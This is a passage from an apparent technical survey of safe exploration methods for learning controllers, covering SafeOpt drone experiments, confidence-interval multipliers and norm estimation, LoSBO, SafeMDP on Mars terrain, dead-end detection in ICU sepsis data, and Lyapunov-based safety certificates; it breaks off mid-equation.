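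The researchers gave the algorithm 10,000 combinations of the two numbers and deliberately included some certain to cause a crash. It started from a stable controller that flew poorly. They set the safety threshold slightly below that controller's score, because a threshold equal to that score would have left no margin for certifying any neighboring combinations as safe. They used a multiplier of 2 and a length scale of 0.05, on axes running from −0.6 to 0.1.

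The first three tests were close together, the next ones spread out across the safe set, and later ones clustered around the best settings. After 30 flights, which tested less than a third of 1% of the combinations, the algorithm had found a controller that moved the drone quickly and smoothly. No flight had scored below the threshold. An ordinary optimizer would have started with the most uncertain combination, which makes the drone unstable.

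Thirty safe flights are weak evidence by themselves. Even if we treat them as independent, they are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10% per flight, by the rule of three. The case for safety therefore depends mainly on the assumptions behind the kernel, which the researchers had deliberately made cautious.

The same group's drone did crash in the experiments for their 2016 paper. Berkenkamp and colleagues were tuning a more complex controller and scored it only on how closely the drone followed its target position. They applied the safety threshold to that same score. The algorithm moved toward aggressive settings, which tracked the target well but also amplified errors in the sensor readings, and eventually the drone had a serious crash. The researchers explained that the score did not properly represent safety. A learner can predict its score correctly and still have an accident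 if the score doesn't measure safety.

A repeat of the experiment added a second constraint, which limited the drone's rotation speed to 0.5 radians per second. This limit was tight, because the maneuver is hard to perform below 0.4. This time the algorithm stopped expanding before it reached the dangerous settings and broke neither constraint. It improved the flight by increasing the damping instead.

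In another test, the drone flew circles with a radius of one meter. After tuning the controller at 1 meter per second, the researchers added speed to the kernel as another dimension of similarity, so that results from slow flights helped predict faster ones. At each step, the algorithm chose the highest speed for which it could certify a controller. The drone reached 1.8 meters per second while staying within the limits on rotation and tracking error. The best settings for 1 meter per second would have been unsafe at that speed.

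### A medical test

Sui and colleagues also applied SafeOpt to electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, a treatment meant to restore movement after an injury. The data came from 351 stimulations of injured rats, covering 126 electrode configurations. Four numbers give the positions of the positive and negative electrodes in each configuration. Because bad configurations are often painful and can set back recovery, the muscle response had to stay above a threshold.

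Over 300 rounds on these data, SafeOpt explored a large part of the reachable set and rarely chose an unsafe configuration. An optimizer without a safety rule quickly broke the limit. As in the drone's crash, safety depends heavily on whether the measured quantity represents the harm. A strong muscle response shows that the stimulation is working, but the same configuration could still hurt.

### How people handle the same kind of task

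In *Generalization and Search in Risky Environments* (2018), Schulz, Wu and colleagues had people play a game that closely resembles SafeOpt's problem. In the first experiment, 61 people recruited online chose among 21 options along a line, where neighboring options tended to give similar rewards. They saw one safe option at the start of each round and then had up to ten choices. A reward below a red line ended the round. Between 55% and 80% of the options were below the red line, depending on the group.

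The researchers then worked out which options SafeOpt would have classified as safe, as possible maximizers and as expanders, and checked how each label related to players' choices. With the other labels held equal, being safe multiplied the odds that a player would choose an option by about 2.3, as did being a possible maximizer, while being an expander multiplied them by 0.64. Players looked for good rewards among options they trusted to be safe, but they tended to avoid the expanders, which would have shown them how far the safe region extended.

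The second experiment had 62 participants and a grid of 121 options. Each person played five rounds with a threshold and five without. Participants were now slightly more likely to choose an option if it was an expander, by a factor of about 1.1, but far more likely to choose it if it was safe, by a factor of about 6. Of the strategies compared, the one that best predicted choices in the rounds with a threshold favored the options most likely to be above it. Surprisingly, people scored higher in these rounds, apparently because they explored more widely in the rounds without a threshold.

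People did not always judge similarity well. In the first experiment, a Gaussian process fitted to their choices suggested that they typically treated rewards as related over about twice the true distance. Those who generalized further also scored worse. This result is tentative, because a model in which people learned about each option separately predicted their choices about as well. In the second experiment, the Gaussian process predicted choices better than that model did, and people seemed to generalize to about the same extent with and without a threshold, but differed in how cautiously they chose. The stakes were also very small, since a bad choice could at worst end a round early in a game with a maximum bonus of one dollar.

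## What happens when the uncertainty estimates are wrong

Players who generalized too far in that game only scored worse. When SafeOpt generalizes too far, its confidence intervals are too narrow, and it may classify an unsafe action as safe and test it. The width of the intervals depends on the kernel and the multiplier β. The designer has to choose both before the first test, when there is almost no data to check them against.

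### Where the multiplier comes from

A prediction μ(x) can miss the true value f(x) because the learner has not tested x itself and because its readings contain noise. Without noise, the error could never exceed B·σ(x), where B is an upper limit on f's RKHS norm. The standard deviation σ(x) reflects how far x is from the tested actions, and B limits how sharply f can bend in between. Noise adds an error whose limit is also proportional to σ(x). The multiplier is the sum of the two parts:

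β = B + (R/s) √( ln det(I + K/s²) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

Here R describes the size of the real noise, s² is the noise variance the designer entered in the Gaussian process, and K is again the table of kernel values between tested actions. The determinant term measures how much the tests have revealed about f. It grows with every test, because each new reading is another chance for noise to mislead the learner. The last term grows as the permitted probability of failure, δ, gets smaller.

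*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) recommends this version because a learner can compute it from the tests it has already run. The older formulas need the maximum information γ, which is hard to calculate.

Suppose R and s are both 0.1, δ is 0.01 and B is 10. Then β is about 13.7 after one test, and about 17.4 after ten tests of unrelated actions. Intervals that wide can stop a learner from exploring at all, and the designer still has to find a value for B. Researchers have therefore set β to a constant, such as 2 in the drone experiments of Berkenkamp and colleagues, 3 in GoSafe, and 4 in a later extension of GoSafe. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used a multiplier from the theory.

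SafeOpt needs intervals that are right for all actions in all rounds, and the function it is used on may be an unusual one. Intervals of two standard deviations on either side of the mean look reasonable because they contain a normally distributed quantity about 95% of the time, but that figure applies to one action picked in advance and a function drawn at random from the Gaussian process.

### Testing the shortcut

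Fiedler and colleagues first checked the intervals without running SafeOpt. They generated 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of 10 on the range from −2 to 2, and 10,000 sets of 100 noisy readings for each function. With β = 2, the function left its intervals somewhere in 27% of the data sets on average. This rate varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. According to the paper, all the readings came from between 0 and 1, which left three quarters of the range without data. That made the test harsh, but an explorer also has to judge actions outside its data.

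They then ran SafeOpt itself, with 20 tests per run. They gave the algorithm the correct kernel and a slope limit 10% above the function's steepest slope, and set the safety threshold slightly below the function's average value. On one function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs with β = 2 tested an unsafe action. No run did when β came from the formula with the true norm of 10, but 1,338 did when the formula used an assumed norm of 2.5, although the requested failure rate was at most 1%. The formula always gives a β larger than the assumed norm, so even these intervals were wider than those with β = 2.

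The figures 2,862 and 1,338 match the worst of the 100 functions in the paper's summary. The averages are much lower:

| Version | Runs that never started exploring | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, true norm 10 | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
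| SafeOpt, assumed norm 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

Performance here means how far the chosen action's value rises above the threshold, as a share of the largest possible rise. With an assumed norm of 2.5, the average rate of unsafe runs is just under 1%. This low average does not show that the guarantee holds, because the guarantee is supposed to cover every function that meets the conditions. An engineer with one machine is dealing with a single function and cannot tell beforehand whether the guarantee fails for it.

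The version with the true norm had no unsafe runs in a million, although a 1% failure rate would have allowed 10,000. Its intervals were therefore much wider than these functions required, which kept it from getting started in 30% of runs.

Doubling the assumed norm to 20 raised that share to 68%. The reason is that with noise of 0.1, σ at an action is about 0.1 after one test, so with B = 20 the interval extends at least 2 below the prediction. If the true value is only 1.5 above the threshold, the test will probably not certify even the action just tried, let alone its neighbors. It would take 16 tests of the same action to reduce that distance to about 0.5, even ignoring the part of β that comes from noise. A designer who picks a huge B to be safe may end up with a learner that never leaves its seed.

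### A kernel that reaches too far

Even a correct formula for β gives wrong intervals if the kernel is wrong. In the earlier single-test example, the learner refused an action one unit from the tested one because that action's lower bound was −0.39. If the designer had set the length scale to 4 instead of 1, the kernel would imply that the two actions are almost the same. The standard deviation would fall from 0.80 to 0.26, and the lower bound would rise to 1.39. The learner would then certify the action by a wide margin from the same single test.

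Fiedler and colleagues tried a length scale four times too long, this time with a rougher family of functions, while still giving SafeOpt the true norm. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. An average cannot be higher than the worst case, so one of these numbers must be wrong. Either way, roughly one run in ten was unsafe. A length scale that was too short worsened the algorithm's performance. Using a different type of kernel with the right length scale barely changed it, which suggests that the length scale matters more than the kernel type.

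### Why tests cannot reveal the norm

The norm can be estimated from the tests, but they give only a lower bound. Many functions pass through any given set of readings. A computer can calculate the smallest norm among these functions, and the true function's norm cannot be lower. But there is no largest norm, because a function can always have another narrow dip between two readings.

With the Gaussian kernel and a length scale of 1, an exact reading of 2 means that the norm is at least 2. A second reading of 2 one unit away raises this minimum to 2.23, while a reading of −2 there would raise it to 4.51. No reading can set a maximum for the norm. As with the canyon in Heaven or Hell, the same readings fit both a harmless function and one with a hidden pit.

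An upper limit therefore needs a further assumption. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) generate random functions that agree with the readings, calculate their norms and choose a value near the top as the estimate. With 64 random functions, the method can give 99% confidence that its estimate has at least a 90% chance of being high enough. The designer no longer has to guess the limit, but has to assume that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions.

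Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, take exact readings of f on finer and finer grids and calculate the smallest norm f could have given each set of readings. This minimum rises as the grids get finer. If f is smoother than membership in the kernel's function space requires, the gap between the minimum and the true norm shrinks as a power of the grid spacing. This faster convergence is called superconvergence. Their first algorithm fits a curve of the form c − c′hᵇ to the squared minimum norms, where h is the spacing, and takes √c as the true norm. Their second gets an upper limit on the norm by adding up the increases that are still to come.

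On test functions with known norms, both algorithms came within about half a percent of the true value. Wenzel and colleagues say the second one always gives an upper limit, but in one of their own tests it gave 4.49873 for a norm of 4.49880. The error is tiny, and it fits their description of the algorithms as partly heuristic, because the theory describes ever finer grids while a computer has to stop at one of them.

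One control example used an estimate of the norm of a chemical reactor's control rule to set error limits around a model built from 50 readings. The limits held at all 10,000 grid points checked.

Requiring extra smoothness is milder than requiring a known norm. The bigger obstacle for exploration is that the method needs noise-free readings on a dense grid, all of which must be safe to take. A learner that could take such readings would not need to explore cautiously. The method is more useful when f comes from a computation, as the reactor's control rule does. It does not yet cover the Gaussian kernel, one of the most popular choices.

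### Relying on a slope limit alone

LoSBO, which Fiedler and colleagues propose in the same paper, takes the norm out of the safety decision altogether. The name stands for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization. The designer supplies a limit L on the slope of f and a limit E on the size of the noise. After testing x and reading y, the learner adds to its safe set every action x′ for which

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

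The noise is never larger than E, so f(x) is at least y − E. Between x and x′, f can fall by at most L·d(x, x′), so f(x′) is at least y − E − L·d(x, x′). The rule requires this lower bound to be at least h. If the seed is safe and both limits, E and L, are correct, the learner has zero probability of testing an unsafe action.

The learner still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe action to test next, but not to determine which actions are safe. If the kernel or β is wrong, the learner may explore badly, but it stays safe. The engineers can even adjust β during a run. Fiedler and colleagues ran LoSBO with β = 2, the setting that had failed in SafeOpt. LoSBO had no violations and the best average performance of the five versions.

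That comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it would in practice, because the researchers calculated L from the true function, which a real learner cannot do. Estimating L from tests would not help, since those tests would already have to be safe. If L is wrong, the safe set is wrong too. With a reading of 2, E = 0.1, L = 1 and a threshold of 0, LoSBO certifies as safe actions up to 1.9 units away. If the real slope limit were 2, the value at that distance could be as low as −1.9. The noise can also exceed its limit if it is normally distributed, because such noise has no maximum size. Still, engineers often have some idea how fast a machine responds to a change in its settings, or how large a sensor's error can be, while hardly anyone has a similar idea of the size of an RKHS norm.

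LoSBO lacks SafeOpt's guarantee that the learner will eventually find the best reachable action, because the proof relies on using the Gaussian process to help decide what is safe, which LoSBO does not do. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO explores some functions poorly, although they have not encountered one.

### Allowing a fixed share of violations

Another repair makes no assumption about the shape of f, but accepts some unsafe tests. In *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) let the designer choose a violation rate α above zero. Online conformal prediction adjusts a model's intervals according to how often they have been wrong so far. The learner keeps a tally that rises after an unsafe test and falls after a safe one, and a higher tally means a larger β. Once the tally reaches 1, β becomes infinite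 and the learner may test only its seed until the tally falls below 1.

Suppose the plan is 50 tests with α = 0.3, the tally starts at 0 and the update rate is 2, the value in the paper's simulations. Each unsafe test then adds about 1.45 to the tally, and each safe one subtracts about 0.55. After a violation, the learner has to return to the seed. β is then about 1.6 after one safe test, about 0.45 after two and 0 after three. When β is 0, the learner treats every action with a prediction above the threshold as safe, however uncertain the prediction is.

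When the learner can tell exactly which tests were unsafe, the share of unsafe tests at the end of the planned run is guaranteed to be at most α, for any f. When readings are noisy, the learner also counts readings slightly above the threshold as violations, and the limit then holds with a chosen probability, provided the learner has some knowledge of the noise.

Zhang and colleagues compared the method with SafeOpt using a length scale three times too long. SafeOpt's violation rate was above 30% for a substantial part of the run. The new method stayed within its 30% target throughout and found slightly better actions, reaching 97.5% of the best value compared with 94.5% for SafeOpt.

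A target of 30% permits 15 unsafe tests out of 50. The guarantee doesn't limit how bad each one is, and the learner has to survive a violation to count it and become more careful. The method therefore suits a movie service that can tolerate some poor recommendations. Zhang and colleagues also mention drug trials in which a company wants to limit how many of the molecules it tries turn out to have side effects. The method is unsuitable for the Mars rover because raising β after the rover falls into a crater would not help it. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) builds on the method and uses the same update rule.

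### Sampling the noise or the whole function

The formula for β assumes that very large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution. Radar and lidar readings can break this assumption, and so can machines whose noise depends on their settings. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, replace the assumption with samples. Before each test, a computer draws random errors from a model of the noise and takes the largest one as the limit for that reading. With the paper's settings and one measured quantity, this takes 71 draws for the first test and 171 for the 200th. The limits then go into β in place of the usual noise term:

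β = B + √(λ/η) · √(e₁² + … + eₜ²)

Here e₁ to eₜ are the limits for the individual readings, η is the noise setting of the Gaussian process, and λ is a number below 1 that depends on the kernel and the tests.

In a simulation with frequent large errors, the new version stayed safe while one with the standard formula did not. But the researchers had set the standard version's noise size to 0.00001, when the real noise had a standard deviation of about 0.02 even at a setting of 0.1, and more at higher settings. The result therefore shows the effect of a badly wrong noise figure, but not how well the standard formula would work with a reasonable one. The new version also tuned a simulated robot arm for 200 rounds without a violation. It still requires knowing the RKHS norm.

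Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, also drop the norm. Their method generates many random functions, adjusts each to fit the readings, and takes the lowest and highest values at each action as the interval. The designer can include functions with sudden jumps, which a slope limit rules out and standard Gaussian processes handle badly. The number of random functions needed grows with the number of actions. With 100 actions, one unknown function and a 10% risk, the method's formula gives more than 2,000.

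Tokmak and colleagues used their method to tune the controller of a real Furuta pendulum, a rod on a rotating arm, and had no violations in 20 rounds. The method's guarantee depends on the real function behaving like another draw from the designer's model. If the model contains no functions with jumps and the real one has a jump, the intervals can miss it. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks the worst-case guarantee that SafeOpt offers when its assumptions hold.

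### What engineers do in practice

None of these repairs has replaced the constants. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) review 110 studies that tuned real hardware, some without safety constraints, in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*. They find that most practical applications of safe optimization still set β to a fixed value such as 2 or 3. This often voids the theoretical guarantee, but they think it may still produce useful "cautious" behavior. Fiedler and colleagues hold much the same view, based on the many successful applications of SafeOpt.

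The review also notes that one group reported safety violations after choosing the wrong settings for its Gaussian process. Many others fix the settings before a run and do not let the algorithm adjust them. They usually choose short length scales and a kernel that allows fairly rough functions, so the learner generalizes less. Stenger and colleagues add that it is not always clear how to choose these settings when the function is truly unknown.

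LoSBO has been used in practice at least once, to tune a car's steering controller. The valid slope limit it needs is not easy to find, and the review suggests estimating it from a simulation or by measuring how sensitive the machine is to small changes in its settings.

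## Actions that are harmless now but leave no way back

SafeOpt and its repairs assume that every test starts afresh. But a rover's actions change its position, so an action can do no damage and still end the mission. In the Mars simulation from Moldovan and Abbeel's *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, the rover can drive down slopes of up to 45° but can climb slopes of only up to 5°. Suppose a crater has walls of 20° all the way around. Every cell on the way down is within a slope limit of 29°, so a learner that checks only that limit would judge the descent safe, even with perfectly accurate confidence intervals. The rover would reach the bottom undamaged but be unable to climb out.

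To avoid states with no way back, a learner has to check returnability, that is, whether a safe path leads from a state back to states already known to be safe.

### Safety as the chance of getting home

Moldovan and Abbeel define safety as the ability to return. If the operators may recall the rover at any moment, an exploration policy is safe at level p when there is a return policy that brings the rover home from wherever it is at the recall, with probability at least p. They compare a rover that explores safely to a skier who stays out of a valley with no lift back up.

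A list of forbidden places cannot define this kind of safety, because the risk may depend on how often the rover uses a route. If the rover has a 5% chance of getting stuck on each round trip through a sandy pass, it has a 95% chance of getting home after one trip but only a 60% chance after ten. With p set to 90%, one trip through the pass is safe, but a plan to make ten is not.

The rover can also get stuck even if every map it considers possible shows a way home. Suppose a valley has two exits, one of which is a trap, and the rover cannot tell which. A way home exists, but the rover has only an even chance of choosing it.

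Averaging the possible maps can be badly misleading. Suppose a crater's only exit is either permanently open or permanently closed, with equal probability. On the average map, each attempt to leave succeeds half the time, so at least one of ten attempts would almost certainly succeed. In reality, the chance of getting out is 50%, because if the first attempt fails, so will all the others. In the Mars simulation, a rover that planned with the average map performed as poorly as one with no safety rule, even with p set to 98%.

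The definition is hard to apply exactly. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any policy meets it is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every case quickly as the map grows. They prove this using a map whose passages are open or closed depending on a set of unknown yes-or-no facts. A way home is possible only if some combination of answers makes a given logical formula true, and finding such a combination is a well-known hard problem.

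They therefore use a stricter test that a computer can handle. It plans on the average map, but subtracts a penalty for every action whose result is uncertain:

σ(s, a) = Σ E[ min(0, P(s′) − E[P(s′)]) ]

Here P(s′) is the unknown probability that action a leads from s to s′, E is the average over the possible maps, and the sum covers every s′. The penalty is zero when the probability of each result is known exactly. The computer first finds the return policy with the best penalized score, which gives a lower bound on the chance of getting home from each state. It then searches for the policy that explores most while keeping the penalized average of these bounds at p or above.

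In one of their examples, the rover can get back unless an unseen square has one particular height out of five equally likely ones, so the true chance of return is 80%. The penalty for trying the route is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and the score v satisfies v = −0.32 + 0.8 + 0.2v, which gives v = 60%. The method doubles the estimated chance of failure, so it sometimes rejects policies that meet the definition but never accepts one that doesn't, provided the rover's beliefs about the terrain are right.

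The Mars simulation covered 2 km by 1 km, divided into squares 20 meters wide. Exploration was scored by the drop in entropy (uncertainty) of the rover's height map over 15,000 steps. Ordinary exploration got stuck in a crater and scored 3,214. The cautious method scored 7,680 when p, the required chance of being able to get home, was 98%, 12,660 at 90% and 35,975 at 70%. At 100%, it could not explore at all. The best score allows up to a 30% chance that the rover cannot get home, which few operators of a real rover would accept. The cautious method also took roughly 5 to 11 seconds to plan each step, compared with 1.6 seconds for ordinary exploration.

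### SafeMDP: safe, reachable and returnable

SafeMDP, the algorithm of Turchetta and colleagues, needs less computation because it separates two questions. It assumes that the rover knows where every action leads, and that the same action in the same place always has the same result. Only the safety function f is unknown. The algorithm keeps a set of cells that the rover may visit, beginning with the safe seed, and repeats these steps:

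1. It classifies cells as safe with SafeOpt's similarity rule, using the lower bounds on f in the current set.
2. It finds the cells that the rover can reach from the current set in one move.
3. It finds the cells from which the rover can get back to the current set, passing only through cells classified as safe. To do this, it starts with the current set, adds every safe cell with an action that leads into it, and repeats until there is nothing to add.
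4. It takes the cells that are safe, reachable and returnable as the new set.
5. It picks the most uncertain expander in that set, sends the rover there by the shortest safe path, and updates the Gaussian process with the new measurement.

An example with five cells shows why a cell has to pass all three tests. Suppose f measures how firm the ground is. The rover starts at A and can drive back and forth between A and B. From B it can roll down into a crater, C, but it cannot climb back up to B. The only way out of C is a ramp, D, which the rover can drive in either direction between C and A. Cell E is on top of a cliff above A, so the rover could roll down from E to A but has no way up.

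Suppose the algorithm has classified A, B, C and E as firm but has not yet classified D. The rover may visit B, because it can drive there and back. C is firm and one move away from B, but its exit leads across D, which might be soft, so the rover may not visit C. E is firm and has a way back to A, but the rover cannot get there.

Now suppose a measurement at B certifies the ramp as safe. D joins the set because the rover can reach it from A and return. C joins in the same round, even without a measurement there, because it now has a safe exit. Without the return test, the rover could have rolled into C earlier and found the ramp too soft to use.

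Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rover never enters a cell below the threshold and eventually explores everything that any method could safely reach with measurements accurate to within ε. The proof requires the same conditions as SafeOpt's, and also that the rover can travel between any two cells of the seed without leaving the seed.

### SafeMDP on a map of Mars

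The researchers tested the algorithm on elevation data for a 120-by-70-meter area of Mars, divided into cells one meter wide. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, but the researchers set the limit at 25° to leave a margin. The limit applied only to climbing, so the rover could drive down into a crater in the corner of the map without breaking the limit. They compared SafeMDP with four other methods, running each for 525 rounds or until its first unsafe action.

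| Method | What happened |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater |
| No preference for expanders | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |
| No return test | Soon got stuck in a place with no safe path to its next target |
| No safety limit | Crossed the crater's edge and later attempted an unsafe climb |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe climb after some exploration |

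The rover without a return test stayed within the slope limit throughout, which shows that the limit alone was not enough. The rover without a safety limit checked that it could return, but its model represented Mars as flat, so it seemed able to return from anywhere.

This experiment does not test the theorem, because the researchers used a constant multiplier of 2 and tuned the Gaussian process to get both safety and good coverage on this terrain.

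### When actions do not lead where expected

A rover that skids may end up in a different cell from the one it was heading for. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) drops SafeMDP's assumption that every action has one certain result, but the method still requires known probabilities for the possible results.

Suppose a rover is driving along a crater's rim. When it tries to move to a cell, it gets there 35% of the time and otherwise slides into one of two diagonal neighbors, one of which is in the crater. SafeMDP would allow the move because the intended cell is safe. The new method allows a move only if every cell where the rover might end up is safe and the rover can get back from it.

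Its return test is also stricter. A cell passes if some action has a chance of bringing the rover closer to the current set and no chance of taking it out of the cells that pass. The algorithm removes the cells that fail and repeats the test, because each removal can make other cells fail. The rover will eventually get back from any cell that remains, though it may need many attempts.

Shinde and colleagues ran 80 simulated trials with these skidding odds. Their method reached its goal every time without entering an unsafe cell. An older algorithm that ignored chance entered an unsafe cell in 65% of trials. By the rule of three, 80 safe trials are still compatible with a failure rate of almost 4%.

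The guarantee of return holds only on a grid. For continuous positions, the researchers left out the return test because tracking the sets became too difficult. Over 425 trials, this version reached the goal in 70% and broke the safety limit in 7%, while the older algorithm reached the goal in 42% and broke the limit in 50%. The new version did neither in the remaining 23% or so, and the researchers acknowledge that it can get stuck.

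Yang and colleagues instead drop the assumption that the learner knows where its actions lead. It still knows which states are unsafe. It starts with a model that lists several possible results for each action, and the list must include the true result. This is still a lot to know in advance, but engineers can often build such a list from the physics of a machine and a range of plausible values for its mass or friction.

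One test problem shows how danger can be delayed. An object moves along a line and must stay between −20 and 20. At each step its position changes by its speed, and then the controller can change the speed by at most 2. At position 10 with a speed of 6, the object is still within the limits, but even with full braking it moves to 16, then 20, then 22. At a speed of 5, it could still have stopped in time.

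To find such states, the algorithm computes a danger score G for every state x and action u:

G(x, u) = c(x) + (1 − c(x)) · γ · max min G(x′, u′)

Here c(x) is 1 if x is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and γ is the discount factor. The maximum is over the listed results x′ and the minimum is over the next actions u′, so the formula assumes the worst result and the best response at every step. If the worst case leads to an unsafe state in N steps, the score is γ to the power N. If the learner can stay safe forever, the score is zero, and the action belongs to what Yang and colleagues call the feasible zone.

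The learner tries every action in the zone and replaces each list of possible results with the one it observes. It then shortens the lists outside the zone by using a Lipschitz constant to cross off results that differ too much from those of similar actions. Shorter lists allow a larger zone, so the process repeats until neither the lists nor the zone changes. Finding every result that could be crossed off is NP-hard, so the practical version uses a simpler test that may miss some.

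In three simulated tasks, the learner never broke a constraint. It found all of the largest possible zone for the object on a line, 96% of it for a unicycle avoiding an obstacle, and 52% for a pendulum. These results depended heavily on the value used for the Lipschitz constant. For the object on a line, where the true value was 1.73, the learner still found the whole zone with a value of 1.90, but only about 1% of it with 2.00.

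A learner that stays inside a feasible zone may also be unable to return to where it was. If a rover can sit on a crater floor forever without harm, the floor is part of the zone even if the rover cannot leave. Yang and colleagues assume that the experimenter can start a new run from any state, which solves this problem in a simulation but not for a real rover on Mars.

### Learning dead ends from bad outcomes

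When no model is available, a learner may still have records of past runs, including some that ended badly. Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, call a state a dead end if it leads to a bad final state whatever the learner does, even if that final state is many steps away. For example, a rover trapped in a crater can keep driving around until its battery fails.

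Their method learns a separate value function for danger, Q. It uses a reward r of −1 for a step into a bad final state and 0 for every other step. After each recorded step from s to s′, the standard Q-learning rule adjusts the value of the action a that caused it:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The step size α is between 0 and 1. The maximum is over the actions available in s′, and it is 0 if s′ is a final state.

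In the crater, the last action before the battery fails is the first to get a value of −1. Once every action in that state has a value of −1, the state's maximum is also −1, and that value passes back to the state before it. This continues up to the crater's rim, where the rover could have driven away instead. Driving away has a value of 0, so the maximum at the rim is 0 and the −1 goes no further. The step over the rim therefore gets a value of −1, but the harmless drive that led there does not.

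Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, prove that once the values are correct, −Q(s, a) is the lowest possible probability of a bad end after action a, assuming the best choices from then on. Both papers use the values to limit how often a policy may choose an action:

π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q(s, a)

If an action leads to a dead end 80% of the time, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time, and it may never choose an action that always leads to one. This is a weak limit for a physical machine. If an action has even odds of leading to a dead end, the policy may still choose it half the time, which gives a 25% chance of disaster at each such decision. The 2019 paper aimed instead to save training time in environments such as the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where ordinary exploration wastes many steps in dead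 ends.

The method also can't avoid bad endings until it has encountered some. If all the values start at zero, an untried action looks perfectly safe.

Hospitals already have records of bad outcomes. The 2021 study used data on 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. It divided treatment into four-hour steps, each with 25 options that combined five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of a drug that raises blood pressure. One neural network learned to estimate the risk of death using the rule above, and another learned to estimate the chance of recovery. The researchers raised a red flag when the median estimate across the 25 treatments rose to a 25% risk of death or fell to a 75% chance of recovery.

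They tested the networks on 2,942 patients whose data they had kept out of training. Of the patients who died, 32.6% stayed under a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors. The method identified only 2.7% of the patients who died as in a dead end up to 48 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. If these rates held for the whole test group, they would give about eight correct warnings and five false ones, because far more patients survived than died.

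Fatemi and colleagues warn that a red flag does not prove a dead end, which in theory requires a 100% risk. They had not tested the method at another hospital or asked clinicians to check its advice. A treatment may also look more dangerous in the records than it is, because doctors tend to give the strongest treatments to the sickest patients.

A learner can also mistake a safe state for a dead end if it judges the state by its current policy. A careful driver can turn around at a crater's rim even if a clumsy one would probably fall in. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) therefore estimates the danger under the safest policy available. If every dead end leads to failure within H steps, its discounted cost is at least γ to the power H − 1, where γ is the discount factor, while a safe state has a cost of 0. With γ = 0.9 and H = 10, any threshold between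 0 and about 0.39 separates the two. The paper proves that this leaves more room to explore than an earlier method that used the current policy, without making exploration less safe. However, the learner has to estimate the safest policy's cost, and an error in that estimate can make it misclassify a state.

### Learning from the order of events

A learner can tell from records that a change is irreversible even if nothing bad follows. If a rover's logs often show it on a crater's rim and later on the floor, but never the other way around, the descent is probably irreversible. By contrast, two neighboring cells on a plain will appear in the logs in either order about equally often.

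In 2021, Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues published a method for detecting irreversible actions. They train a neural network to predict which of two observations from the same run came first. To judge an action, they apply the network to the situations before and after it. If the network predicts their order with near certainty, the learner treats the action as irreversible and can avoid it. The method needs no rewards or labels. In simple simulated tasks, it produced policies that never failed. The researchers also applied it to Sokoban, a puzzle in which a box pushed into a corner can never be moved out.

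The order of events depends on both what the rover could have done and what it chose to do. If it always drove east, every eastward move would look irreversible, even on flat ground. A clock or a draining battery in the observations would make the order of any two events obvious. Some irreversible actions, such as drilling into a rock to collect a sample, are the purpose of the mission.

Like the dead-end method, this one can judge an untried action only by its resemblance to recorded ones. If all the logs come from a plain, they include no descent that the rover could not reverse, and the network may mistake the first crater rim for a gentle slope.

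## Lyapunov and barrier functions as proofs of safety

SafeMDP can search for a way back because it has a map of cells and can trace paths between them. A pendulum, a car or a drone has no such map, because its state is a list of continuously varying numbers, such as angles and speeds. A bad action may also take many steps to cause harm. For such machines, control engineers look for a function of the state whose change over a single step proves that all later steps are safe. They call this function a certificate, and the two main kinds are Lyapunov functions and barrier functions.

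### A one-step check that covers all later steps

A swing that nobody pushes loses energy to friction until it hangs still. A Lyapunov function extends this reasoning to machines under active control. It is a smooth function v that, like the swing's energy, is zero at the goal state and positive everywhere else. The states where v is at most some number c form a level set, like the part of a bowl below a certain height.

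Suppose a policy lowers v from every state in the level set except the goal. A machine that starts in the set has a v of at most c. Each step lowers v, so the machine stays in the set and the same condition applies to the next step. If the machine's behavior is continuous, v cannot level off above zero, so the machine eventually settles at the goal. The level set is therefore a region of attraction, a set of states from which the policy always brings the machine to its goal.

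The proof works only if every state in the level set passes the check. Take v(x) = x² with the goal at 0, and suppose the policy moves the machine from 1 to 0.8 and then to 1.5. The state 1 passes because the first step lowers v from 1 to 0.64, but 0.8 fails because the second step raises v to 2.25.

### Applying the check to a machine that is only partly known

The check requires knowing where each action leads. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, split the next state x′ into two parts:

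x′ = m(x, u) + g(x, u)

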